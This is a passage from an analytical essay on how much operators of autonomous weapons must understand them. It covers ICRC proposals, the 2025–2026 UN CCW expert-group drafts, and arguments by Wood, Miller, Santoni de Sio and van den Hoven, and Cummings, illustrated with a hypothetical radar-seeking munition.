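The ICRC proposes the most demanding standard. Since 2021 it has proposed that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or manner of use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use of all the others. The first ban concerns only how well people understand a weapon's effects, so it would not require users to read the software.

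Explaining a weapon's effect is different from explaining its code. If the library version of the munition hits a trawler, it is enough to explain that the weapon reacts to radar pulses, that the boat's navigation radar resembled a listed type, and that the box included the port. Any commander can follow this. Explaining the code would require showing how the software compared the measurements with one library entry and why a programmer had set its tolerance so wide. That detail helps the engineer who must correct the fault, but the commander doesn't need it to choose the next box.

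The two tasks are harder to separate when a neural network does the matching. Suppose the network version passes over three trawlers, all with their radars on, and dives on the middle one. An investigator can still say that the munition responds to radar and that the port was inside the box, but nobody can say why it picked that boat over the other two. This partial explanation is enough for a commander deciding whether to keep the weapon away from ports, but not for one who wants to know whether retraining has fixed the fault. The ICRC's word "sufficiently" has to cover both cases. Some critics doubt that explanations add anything once predictions are reliable.

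### The UN text in 2025

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus, has discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty for years. Its 2023 report listed training and instructions for operators among the ways to keep such weapons within the law, but did not specify what the training should teach. States then gave the group until 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

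The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. Reaching Critical Will, which follows the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), lists a first version from November 2024 and further ones from March and May 2025 in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Its *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that by September, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text.

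The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Like the ICRC's formula, this requires that effects be predictable, but it

 adds that they must be limited and drops the requirement that they be explained. Under a further provision, the people responsible for using the weapon should be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A commander who knows little about the munition's software could thus come closer to compliance by confining its use to a smaller area.

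The draft's provisions on understanding resemble those of the Political Declaration. States should ensure that people understand a weapon's "capabilities and limitations" and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. They should do this through testing, including realistic simulations, and through guidance, training and instructions for operators and the responsible chain of command. A later part on accountability adds "understandable human-machine interfaces" and repeats the phrase about capabilities and limitations. The draft does not use the words "predictable", "explainable" or "traceable".

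Under one provision, the system should not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Without such a rule, even a trained operator who understood the weapon correctly at launch could be wrong about it later in the mission.

### Predictability and explainability return

At informal consultations in January 2026, some participants objected that the draft omitted previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems. In March the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the paragraph on understanding, but argued that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects also depends on its predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. WILPF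 reported that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text rose from over 40 to over 70 during that month's session.

By the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the words were back in the draft. The main evidence for what delegations said there comes from unofficial UN transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. *6th Meeting* (United Nations, 2026), the transcript for 2 September, records that Mexico welcomed the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability. Another version of the transcript shows that Mexico saw them as a foundation for meaningful human control. A state that must ensure all three needs to know what each requires, because a weapon can have one of these qualities and lack another. Delegations also argued over qualifiers such as "adequately" and "sufficiently".

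According to the United Nations transcript of his remarks, In den Bosch removed "adequate" from the paragraph because delegations had found it ambiguous. He also corrected an omission by requiring that a weapon's effects be predictable, as well as its operation. This second change matters for cases like the munition over the fishing port. Its operation is entirely predictable, since it dives on any pulse that matches, but its effects are not, because nobody knows which boats will have their radars on. He also adjusted a reference to the chain of command to cover the personnel who actually control the systems, who may not be the people in the wider chain.

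In the United Nations transcript of its statement, one delegation asked to keep the word "anticipated" before "effects" in the text, because the legal standard looks forward from the time of the attack and does not require perfect prediction. Courts have used this standard to judge commanders. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The standard also suits these weapons, because their operators can still foresee a range of possible strikes.

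On 3 September the chair circulated a new draft. He told delegates that understanding "is difficult to ensure", so states would instead ensure that the matter "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The December wording concerned whether people actually understand, which a state might fail to achieve even with good training, while the new wording concerns whether the weapon and its documentation make understanding possible. The commander who launched the munition over the port without opening the manual did not understand the weapon, although a careful reader could have. For opaque weapons, however, the new wording could be stricter, since no amount of training helps if nobody is able to understand the weapon.

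He acknowledged in the same speech that some delegations, which he did not name, did not regard certain terms in this paragraph as agreed terms of the law of armed conflict, or as having a shared meaning. He kept the paragraph because many others attached great importance to it, and added an explanation of what the concepts required in this context. The American delegation, speaking that day about the whole text, wanted it to distinguish clearly between statements of existing law and everything else. Switzerland regarded the draft as the minimum basis for going further and warned against diluting it.

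Türkiye stated the sharpest reservation the next day. According to the United Nations transcript, it would join the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard, and that nothing in the report required states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". The December draft had encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, so Türkiye was guarding against a later reading of words like "traceable" rather than answering a demand in that draft. Its reservation leaves states free to teach their own operators how a weapon works, which is different from giving code to another government.

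The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. In den Bosch summarised it the following week at a preparatory meeting covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". His summary did not mention explainability or predictability. Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia accepted human control as an important element but wanted states to decide its forms and methods, which would let each government set its own standard for what operators must know.

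| Text | Date | Legal force | Who must understand | What they must understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2012, reissued 2023 | Binding within the Department of Defense | Operators and commanders | The interface; the autonomy's functioning, capabilities and limitations |
| US "traceable" principle | 2020 | Department policy | "Relevant personnel" | Technology, development processes and operational methods |
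| NATO principle | 2021, kept in 2024 | Political commitment | Not specified | AI applications |
| ICRC proposal | Since 2021 | None | Users | The weapon's effects, which they must also predict and explain |
| UK "understanding" principle | 2022 | Policy, with internal rules since 2024 | "Relevant individuals", according to role | Systems and their outputs |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | Not binding | Those who use AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limitations |
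| Council of Europe Assembly resolution | 2023 | Not binding | Those exercising control | The weapon |
| GGE on LAWS rolling text | December 2025 | Draft | Operators and chain of command | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects |
| GGE elements, as the chair summarised them | September 2026 | Not binding | Not specified | Use and anticipated effects, which must be capable of being understood |

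### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

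*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 states had pushed for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a stronger mandate. The disagreement was chiefly about whether the rules should be legally binding. The three states may still accept a requirement for operators to know their weapons' capabilities and limitations, and the United States has imposed one on its own forces since 2012.

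In August the ICRC (2026) had called the group's draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but asked for additions such as a ban on weapons that target people. Anews reports that after the conference the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. It also noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

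For now, operators' training depends mainly on national policy. American forces that field the radar-seeking munition would have to teach its operators how its autonomy works, even if the Deputy Secretary had waived the senior review. A state that has only endorsed the Political Declaration could teach operators the munition's hit rate, error rate and trial conditions without explaining why it mistakes a trawler for a military radar.

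## The view that knowing what the weapon can and cannot do is enough

A state that teaches its operators only the munition's hit rate, error rate and trial conditions may be teaching them enough. Marco Sassòli's standard, that operators know what the weapon can and cannot do, requires little more. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), Sassòli was more hopeful than sceptical about such weapons, having seen people commit many violations in real conflicts. He observed that a robot cannot hate, fear or tire, and that because it has no survival instinct, it can delay using force until it is clear that the target is legitimate. He also thought it more reasonable to expect compliance with the law from someone who builds a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on the battlefield. If compliance depends mostly on the builder, the operator mainly needs to know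 how well the builder succeeded.

His optimism depended on the machine perceiving the legally relevant information, applying the law to it, and never doing what its makers did not want. He also asked for agreed measures for comparing the results of such weapons with those of human attackers. However, he was writing about systems that could learn or adapt as their surroundings changed, and none existed in 2014. An operator's knowledge of what such a system cannot do might be out of date by the end of the mission. The standard fits the radar-seeking munition better, because its software stays the same from launch to impact.

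### Wood's argument about explanations

Wood (2024) gives the view its fullest defence in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. Explainable AI research tries to explain a system's behaviour in ways people can understand. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led much of the early work. Wood argues that explanations matter much less to the people who use weapons than to the people who build them.

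Wood starts with weapons that contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals has no hidden reasoning to explain, and neither does a ship's gun that identifies threats mainly by their speed and heading. He argues that the user needs predictability. In his view, someone who knows when the weapon will work and when it will fail, and acts on that knowledge, can use it lawfully and ethically without being able to say why it picks its targets. He grants that knowing why might help people learn the "dos and don'ts" faster, but says they don't need to be engineers to recognise a situation that is likely to cause an accident.

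This argument is right about explanation software. Nobody needs such software for the Shrike missile because anyone trained on it already knows that it flies towards radar pulses. But training on simple weapons provides functional understanding with almost no extra effort, so we can't tell from them whether a user could do without that understanding.

Wood then turns to opaque systems, some of which do jobs where they are unlikely to attack the wrong target. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a recent competition, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several aspects of close-range air combat. Nobody can fully trace the AI pilots' decisions, but Wood sees little danger that they would attack the wrong target in a fight between jets.

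Harder cases arise where civilians may be present. Holland Michel's UNIDIR study describes a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot know what it will encounter inside, so they cannot know exactly what it will do. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and even of a machine that always produces the same output from the same input. The useful question is what the system will do given various inputs. By that test, the library version of the munition is predictable even over the fishing port. Wood then supposes, for the sake of argument, that opacity prevents this kind of prediction, and asks whether explanations would make it possible again.

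He thinks explanations would not help with an off-the-loop weapon, because nobody is there to read them during the flight. An explanation given before launch would have to list every factor that might affect the result, such as the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. The list would be either too long to use or incomplete.

The supervisor of an on-the-loop weapon can receive explanations in time, but they may be misleading. In an example Wood borrows from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, an image-recognition system examined a photograph of a dog. One heat map marked the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, another marked the evidence for a transverse flute, and the two maps were almost the same. A supervisor who relied on such a map could see that the system had used a sensible part of the picture and still approve an absurd identification.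 A fuller explanation might expose the mistake, but it would take longer to read and might require training in computer science.

Wood also expects explanations to make people overconfident. An army might assume that anyone who has trained on one explainable system can run another, or treat explainability as an "ethical check box" and cut back on training. Experiments with operators can test these predictions. Wood does not object to explanations in the laboratory, where they help engineers train a system and find out why it has started doing something new.

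Most of these points are objections to explaining single decisions in the middle of a battle. They barely apply to functional understanding, which the user learns beforehand and which can be as short as "It reacts to radar pulses and cannot tell whose they are." Wood's position becomes controversial only where nobody can supply such an account, as with the neural-network version of the munition. The user then has only the weapon's record to go on, and Wood holds that a good record, combined with close familiarity, can be enough. He assumes that the state is acting in good faith, that the system does not learn in the field, and that its settings are cautious, so that it errs toward missing real targets rather than hitting wrong ones. His argument therefore does not support a force that sets its weapons to attack doubtful matches.

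### Dogs, human minds and medicines

People already rely on many things whose workings they cannot inspect. Wood's main example is the combat assault dog. After long training, such a dog is generally predictable but can still surprise its handler, and nobody can look into its mind. The handler can usually predict the dog's behaviour better than an animal psychologist can, even though the psychologist may be better at explaining what drives dogs in general. Wood says, for example, that he can recognise at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy. He could tell a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster and more frantically when food is nearby, but the stranger would not know how Buddy normally sniffs.

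The example supports functional understanding at least as well as it supports a bare record of behaviour. Wood defines most of the six kinds of sniffing by the reason for it, and he says the reason determines what he has to do. If Buddy knows there is food about, Wood puts him on the leash at once, because some human food is poisonous to dogs. Wood doesn't know the neurology behind the sniffing. Someone who knew only how often Buddy eats things on walks would have something like a behaviour envelope, and would look after him less well.

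A handler's skill also comes from long experience with one animal, whereas an operator may take a munition out of its crate and launch it the same day. Wood proposes that armies give each opaque system, or small group of linked systems, a dedicated handler who ideally trains alongside it from an early stage. This is realistic for a reusable aircraft, but hardly for a munition that destroys itself on its first mission. Unlike dogs, however, copies of the same software version respond in much the same way, so experience with one munition carries over to the next, at least until the software changes.

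Distance is a more serious difference. A dog handler watches for cues and can call the dog back, but nobody can watch or recall the munition after launch. Wood acknowledges many differences between animals and machines. The analogy works best for a supervised system with a regular crew, and worst for the off-the-loop weapons that worry people most.

A British training card, *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, uses a police dog to explain responsibility. The card, produced with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, draws on a 2022 book by Deane Baker. If a well-trained dog acts out of character because of an unexpected change in its surroundings, the handler is not necessarily at fault. If the change was predictable, or the dog was poorly trained, the handler may be entirely responsible. The card also ties control to knowledge. A person who does not know that a device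 has an off switch cannot use the switch to control it, and an unmarked dial that steers left or right by an unknown amount gives only "bare control". The user of that dial needs markings rather than a wiring diagram, which fits the view that knowing what a device can and cannot do is enough. A weapon, however, can surprise its user in far more ways than a dial can.

Human judgement is opaque too. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a lawyer at the American Red Cross and an army reserve officer, describes experiments showing how poorly people know their own reasons. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to say Tide when asked to name a detergent, but none of them mentioned the pair when explaining their choice. In another experiment, people picked the more attractive of two photographs, and the researcher sometimes gave them the one they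 had rejected. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time, and those who missed it readily explained a choice they had not made. Kovite also discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. He gave sensible reasons, such as the small number of missiles, but also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite thinks the feeling probably mattered more.

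Armies trust soldiers with lethal decisions based on their training and record. A defender of the capability view can therefore ask why a machine with an equally good record should have to pass a further test. Kovite herself, however, favours explainable AI, because a machine that could report its reasons accurately would be easier to correct than a person.

Human reasoning is also only partly opaque. Kovite notes that people can often identify what influenced them if the influence was noticeable and plausible, and they can question one another. Before American forces mistakenly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing about 40 civilians, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The soldier on the ground gave the circular answer that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people in it were hostile. The exchange did not prevent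 the strike, but it gave the soldier a chance to stop it, which nobody has with a munition that lacks a radio link.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made another comparison, with medicines that doctors prescribe before anyone knows their mechanism. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane explained how it works only in 1971. Until then, doctors could still learn what dose to give and which patients should avoid it. A drug's label resembles a behaviour envelope, and aspirin's was good enough for seventy years. But unlike a headache, an enemy adapts to what is used against him. Once he learns that the munition dives on certain pulses, he can fit a transmitter that produces them to a decoy or a ferry. Trials conducted before he thought of this will not show how often it happens.

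### Control by limits set in advance

In his article, published online in November 2025, Wood instead asks how far people can narrow what a weapon can do. His example is an office thermostat set to 72°F (22°C), which heats and cools the room without his involvement or any understanding of his reasons. He then imagines a smarter thermostat that learns to sense how warm he feels and that he can adjust only in the early morning. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers as a result. Wood insists that the thermostat was under his control throughout and that he forgot to think about his colleague.

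Wood applies the same reasoning to weapons, using a distinction from Sean Welsh. In the "policy loop" people set the rules, and in the "firing loop" the machine carries them out. In his view, meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. They can limit the hardware. A drone carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. They can also limit where and when a weapon is used, for instance by waiting until night to send out the anti-tank weapon that confuses farm machinery with tanks, since farmers are then indoors but tanks may still be moving. And they can adjust the targeting rules, for instance by requiring several sensors to agree, or by switching off a seismic sensor on soft ground, where tanks hardly shake the earth.

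Limits on place and time are especially useful for opaque weapons because they apply regardless of what the software has learned. As long as the munition stays inside its permitted area, nobody needs to know how its network classifies a trawler's radar to be sure that trawlers elsewhere are safe. Suppose the commander shrinks that area from a square 20 kilometres on a side to one of 5 kilometres, and cuts the flight from two hours to 30 minutes. The area falls from 400 square kilometres to 25, and the area multiplied by the time falls from 800 square kilometre-hours to 12.5, a factor of 64. If boats switched on their radars at uniformly random places and times, the expected number doing so within the munition's reach would fall by the same factor. The chance of finding an enemy radar may also fall steeply, unless the commander has a good idea of where it is.

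Boats are not spread evenly, so a small box around the port is worse than a large one in the desert. Choosing good limits requires some idea of what to keep the weapon away from. Wood's commander knows to wait for nightfall only because someone has found out what the weapon confuses with tanks. If nobody has catalogued a network's confusions, the cautious course is to keep the weapon away from all civilians and civilian objects, which is possible on the open sea or along an evacuated front. The ban proposed by the ICRC (2022) depends on how people use a weapon as well as on its design, so it might cover a weapon in a town but not the same weapon in an empty desert.

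*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) goes further in defence of these weapons, arguing that critics who say the weapons cannot tell lawful targets from protected ones ignore how armed forces actually develop and deploy them. But the ICRC warns in its position paper of a trend towards loosening the constraints on their use. It says that most autonomous weapons have operated where there are no civilians, against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and often under supervision. As these constraints loosen, operators depend more on knowing what the weapon might mistake for a target.

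Wood's idea of control also requires less of the user than it first appears to. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun and is merely using it criminally. Yet he also writes that "competence is key", and that users must know enough to foresee the outcomes reasonably well and to set limits that narrow them. If a person firing blindly has control, then control does not guarantee that the user knows much, so the requirement of competence has to ensure that knowledge. His comparison with a grenade is also incomplete. A soldier who throws one into a building from which enemies are shooting may not know whether civilians are inside, but does know what a grenade does in a room. The user of an opaque weapon in an unfamiliar place may lack both kinds of knowledge.

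Still, setting limits in advance forces people to think ahead in a way that live supervision may not. Someone launching a weapon that cannot be recalled has to consider bystanders, timing and likely mistakes beforehand. Wood worries more about software that recommends targets, because a person who gets used to deferring to it stops making real choices.

### Responsible command

Miller (2021), an American army lawyer, turns the capability view into a definition. *Command Responsibility* proposes that meaningful human control is the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. Commanders do this by planning, training their forces, setting restrictions and investigating what went wrong, without firing every weapon themselves. A weapon would meet the standard if its design let commanders understand its capabilities and limitations and explain these to their troops, confine it at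 least in time and space, and investigate the causes of anything unexpected.

He works through the example of an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. Its commander could restrict it to roads far from towns and to hours of light traffic, put up roadblocks to keep civilians out, and save her helicopters for the towns, where human pilots are better at telling enemy forces from residents. To use the weapon nearer a town, she might have to give it a list of places it may not fire on. If that still left too much risk, she would need a human supervisor. The enemy might jam the supervisor's link to the weapon, so she would also need to be able to decide beforehand whether it keeps attacking if the link fails. These decisions all depend on error rates and local circumstances, and she could make them without seeing the code.

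The obvious difficulty with this view is that a weapon may do something nobody foresaw. Miller compares this with a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. A commander who reasonably relied on the tests has probably not broken the law. But according to Miller, an unintended action is truly unforeseeable only the first time it happens. After the accident, the commander must have it investigated and reconsider how far she trusts the weapon. If she keeps using it without doing so, she may be criminally liable.

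This reply assumes that people can tell when the same failure has happened twice. Suppose the munition hits a trawler in May, a weather radar in June and a harbour master's radar in July. The third strike was foreseeable if one loose tolerance caused all three, but if the causes were three unrelated faults, each strike was the first of its kind. People cannot tell which is true from a record of hits and misses.

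Miller recognises at least part of the problem. He says that "understandable AI" will be essential, because without it investigators could not establish why a weapon acted as it did, and commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or give it up. His definition therefore requires more than knowledge of capabilities. The extra knowledge is for investigators, who have time and expert help. This agrees with Wood's view that explanations mainly serve troubleshooters. Operators must work within tighter limits until the investigators report.

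### New places and unseen failures

An envelope learned in one setting may not hold in another, as the fishing port example shows. Defenders of the capability view can reply that the envelope includes the conditions under which it holds. An operator who launches at the port anyway has ignored those conditions, and her mistake is not evidence that the envelope left out something she needed to know.

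But no battlefield matches a test range in every respect, and if every difference ruled out using the weapon, nobody could use it outside the range. The reply therefore works only if somebody knows which differences matter. The colour of the sand, for example, does not affect the munition but could cause errors in a weapon guided by a camera.

That person need not be the operator. Testers can vary the conditions and turn their findings into instructions, such as a minimum distance from any harbour, which an operator can follow without knowing the reason. How far testing can do this depends partly on statistics. The instructions will also be cruder than the knowledge behind them. An operator who knows only the minimum distance might keep the munition away from an abandoned harbour but launch it beside a river full of barges with their radars on.

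A list of a weapon's limitations also omits failures that nobody has yet seen or imagined. Readable code does not solve this problem, since programmers overlook faults in their own work. Restricting where and for how long the weapon operates reduces the harm from unknown failures as well as known ones, and operators are not legally to blame for what no reasonable person could have foreseen. These are good answers about harm and blame, but they help less with prevention, because someone who knows only the list has little basis for predicting failures that are not on it.

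Wood concedes that no training can cover every scenario and that AI systems will almost always be able to surprise people. To deal with this, he relies on experienced handlers, who sense trouble from cues that no manual contains. Beyond knowing what the weapon can and cannot do, they have gained a working sense of how it behaves through practice, much as Wood has with Buddy. An operator who receives the munition the day before an attack has no time to gain that sense and has to rely on the list and on tight limits.

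## The view that the knowledge can be spread across the military organisation

Wood's experienced handler and Miller's commander are each one person who knows their weapon well. In a modern attack, though, nobody holds all the relevant knowledge. Analysts know the target, lawyers know the rules, engineers know the guidance system, and the person who releases the weapon may know little about any of them. On this view, we should ask whether the organisation as a whole knows enough, and whether each piece of knowledge reaches the person who needs it, rather than what "the operator" must know.

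### A bomb dropped through cloud

The standard example is Merel Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, which Jensen uses in his argument about who "plans or decides" on an attack. Ekelhof describes the example step by step in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post based on research with more than 50 practitioners.

An F-16 takes off at night in heavy rain to bomb a military compound. Before the flight, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons, a weather forecast and an estimate of the likely civilian harm. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates using satellite signals. The pilot probably never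 sees the compound, and other people may have to find out what the bomb did.

An article in Just Security argues that a pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see has meaningful control, even though the decision rests entirely on sensor data. Article 36 would say that pressing a button at a computer's prompt, without real awareness, is not control, but this pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks this argument about the pilot misses the point, and asks instead how the military organisation ensures control over its critical targeting decisions. A commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly treats human control as the set of structures that people create to manage the conduct of war.

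The example shows that armed forces already let people release weapons without knowing how the guidance works or how the analysts identified the target, but not that this arrangement is reliable. The bomb that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was of the same satellite-guided type. Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, recounts in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019) that the Central Intelligence Agency supplied the coordinates using faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the error.

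Ekelhof's example is also less applicable to autonomous weapons than it seems, because the pieces of knowledge in it are nearly independent. The targeting staff can establish that the compound is military without knowing how the bomb steers, and the engineers can establish how close the bomb lands without knowing what stands at the coordinates. With the radar-seeking munition, the danger comes from a combination of facts. The engineer knows that the software may accept a marine radar, and the planner knows that the box contains a fishing port, but somebody has to know both to recognise the danger.

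### Tracking and tracing

Ekelhof describes how armed forces divide knowledge but gives no test of when the division is good enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a test with two necessary conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted both conditions from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

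*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Here Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method for finding out whether children are at a target tracks their presence if it would report them when they were there and would not when they were absent. The test therefore covers situations that have not occurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed to do it perfectly. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Nobody could have learned this from its results on the original photographs. Somebody had to find out which features it was using, but that person could be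 an engineer in a laboratory.

By this standard, the munition tracks well enough over open desert but badly over the port, where it would dive on a trawler as readily as on a military radar. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may satisfy the condition by arranging the surroundings, and suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. The commander can likewise make up for the weapon's failing by moving the box away from the port.

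Wood's examples count against tracking as a condition of control. On his view, the smart thermostat that chilled his colleague was under his control all along, and so is a gun fired blindly. If he is right, someone who uses a weapon that ignores a moral reason has chosen badly but has not necessarily lost control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree. They say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control, since it responds to her reasons, however bad. But this makes their condition hard to apply to the thermostat, which responded to the reasons its owner had in mind and ignored one he should have considered. The condition does not settle which of these is "relevant". The disagreement affects the definition of control more than the knowledge required, because on either account someone competent has to know beforehand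 what the machine will ignore.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and the possible effects of its use. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for what the system does. This person does not have to be the operator or know the code.

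An airline pilot, for example, relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Van den Hoven argues that the pilot must check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in an emergency, or have somebody else check. Designers must not make these checks unduly difficult. If a flaw that the pilot could not have found causes a crash, the responsibility may lie with people who worked on the aircraft earlier.

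Tracing lets an organisation divide the knowledge, but only up to a point. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a responsibility gap in which programmers are well aware of a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while commanders accept responsibility for its use but overrate what it can do. The necessary knowledge and a sense of responsibility are both present in the organisation, but no one person has both.

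They doubt that commanders can currently fill it. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, listed what a general would have to weigh before deploying such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the software's resistance to tampering and the operators' training. Official procedures can require generals to assess all this, but do not ensure that they can.

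### Certification and weapons reviews

Cummings would move most of the burden away from the moment of attack. Cummings sees little point in treating the pilot as the main safeguard, because a pilot about to release a weapon is also flying the aircraft, watching for missiles and working under severe stress. She proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. Senior officials would certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it is. Separately, the manufacturers and the armed services would have to prove by rigorous testing that the weapon identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and respects the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances.

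She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. In 2019 she thought that no weapon relying on machine-learned vision could meet it against moving targets. She wrote that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors, and gave the example of an algorithm that misidentified a school bus lying on its side. She would also end the indemnity that protects American manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. The companies that know most about a weapon's faults would then have a reason to disclose or correct them.

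Certification reduces what the operator must know but does not eliminate it. A weapon that outperforms people on average may still do worse than they would in a particular setting, such as a fishing port. A certificate therefore has to specify the conditions in which it is valid, and someone close to the attack has to notice when those conditions are no longer met.

The weapons reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires are the obvious place to examine programming detail, because the reviewers can call on engineers and aren't under fire. For the library version of the munition, they could ask for a list of every known civilian radar whose pulses fall within the tolerance of a library entry, and the list would include the marine radar. They could not get such a list from the code of the neural-network version, but they could ask whether the training recordings included fishing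 boats and order new trials if the recordings did not.

How states review weapons in practice is harder to assess, because the Protocol neither prescribes a method nor obliges states to publish their findings. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, report that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. They propose requiring a review panel with at least one independent expert on AI governance and one specialist in the law of armed conflict, and requiring states to deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon becoming ready for use.

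In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Trabucco infers that if a weapon passes its legal review, little suggests that the law separately requires meaningful human control. That gives the review too much weight. An ordinary rifle passes review, and a soldier can still use it to shoot civilians. The munition's reviewers cannot approve its use over a port that no commander has yet chosen, and a later software change may make their findings out of date.

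### From the designer to the operator

Jensen quotes a 2019 British statement that human control comes from "the cumulative effect of multiple safeguards" across a weapon's development and use. These safeguards have a cumulative effect only if the people at each stage learn what those at the previous stage found out.

Suppose the designer gives one library entry a wide tolerance because that enemy radar's pulses vary. The designer gives the testers a list of radar types but not the tolerances, so they have no reason to try the weapon near boats. They fly 200 sorties inland and report four strikes on other emitters, without establishing the cause. The manual's editors record this as "wrong strikes: 2 per cent" and put the trial conditions in an annex. The operator receives a card with the figure but not the annex. Every statement was true, yet the operator has no reason to worry about the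 port.

Even a written warning can be lost at any handover. If a warning had an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving each of three handovers, it would reach the operator only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). It may also arrive in a form that nobody can use, as happened to American Patriot missile crews in 1991. Trabucco adds that the display can change how an operator interprets a correct figure. An operator may respond differently to a screen showing a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile than to one emphasising the 5 per cent probability that it is not.

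Information can fail to pass even between people who work close together. Cummings describes how American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area. Another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighter jets, did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

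The philosopher Steven Umbrello proposes to connect the two ends of this chain by putting the people who plan operations on the design teams. He distinguishes an operational level of control, where planners set the targets, area and limits much as in Ekelhof's account, from a design level, where engineers try to satisfy tracking and tracing. Planners need to know what the designers built to choose a weapon sensibly, and designers can only make it respond to the planners' reasons if they know those reasons. A planner on the design team who asked about harbours could have exposed the wide tolerance years before the attack.

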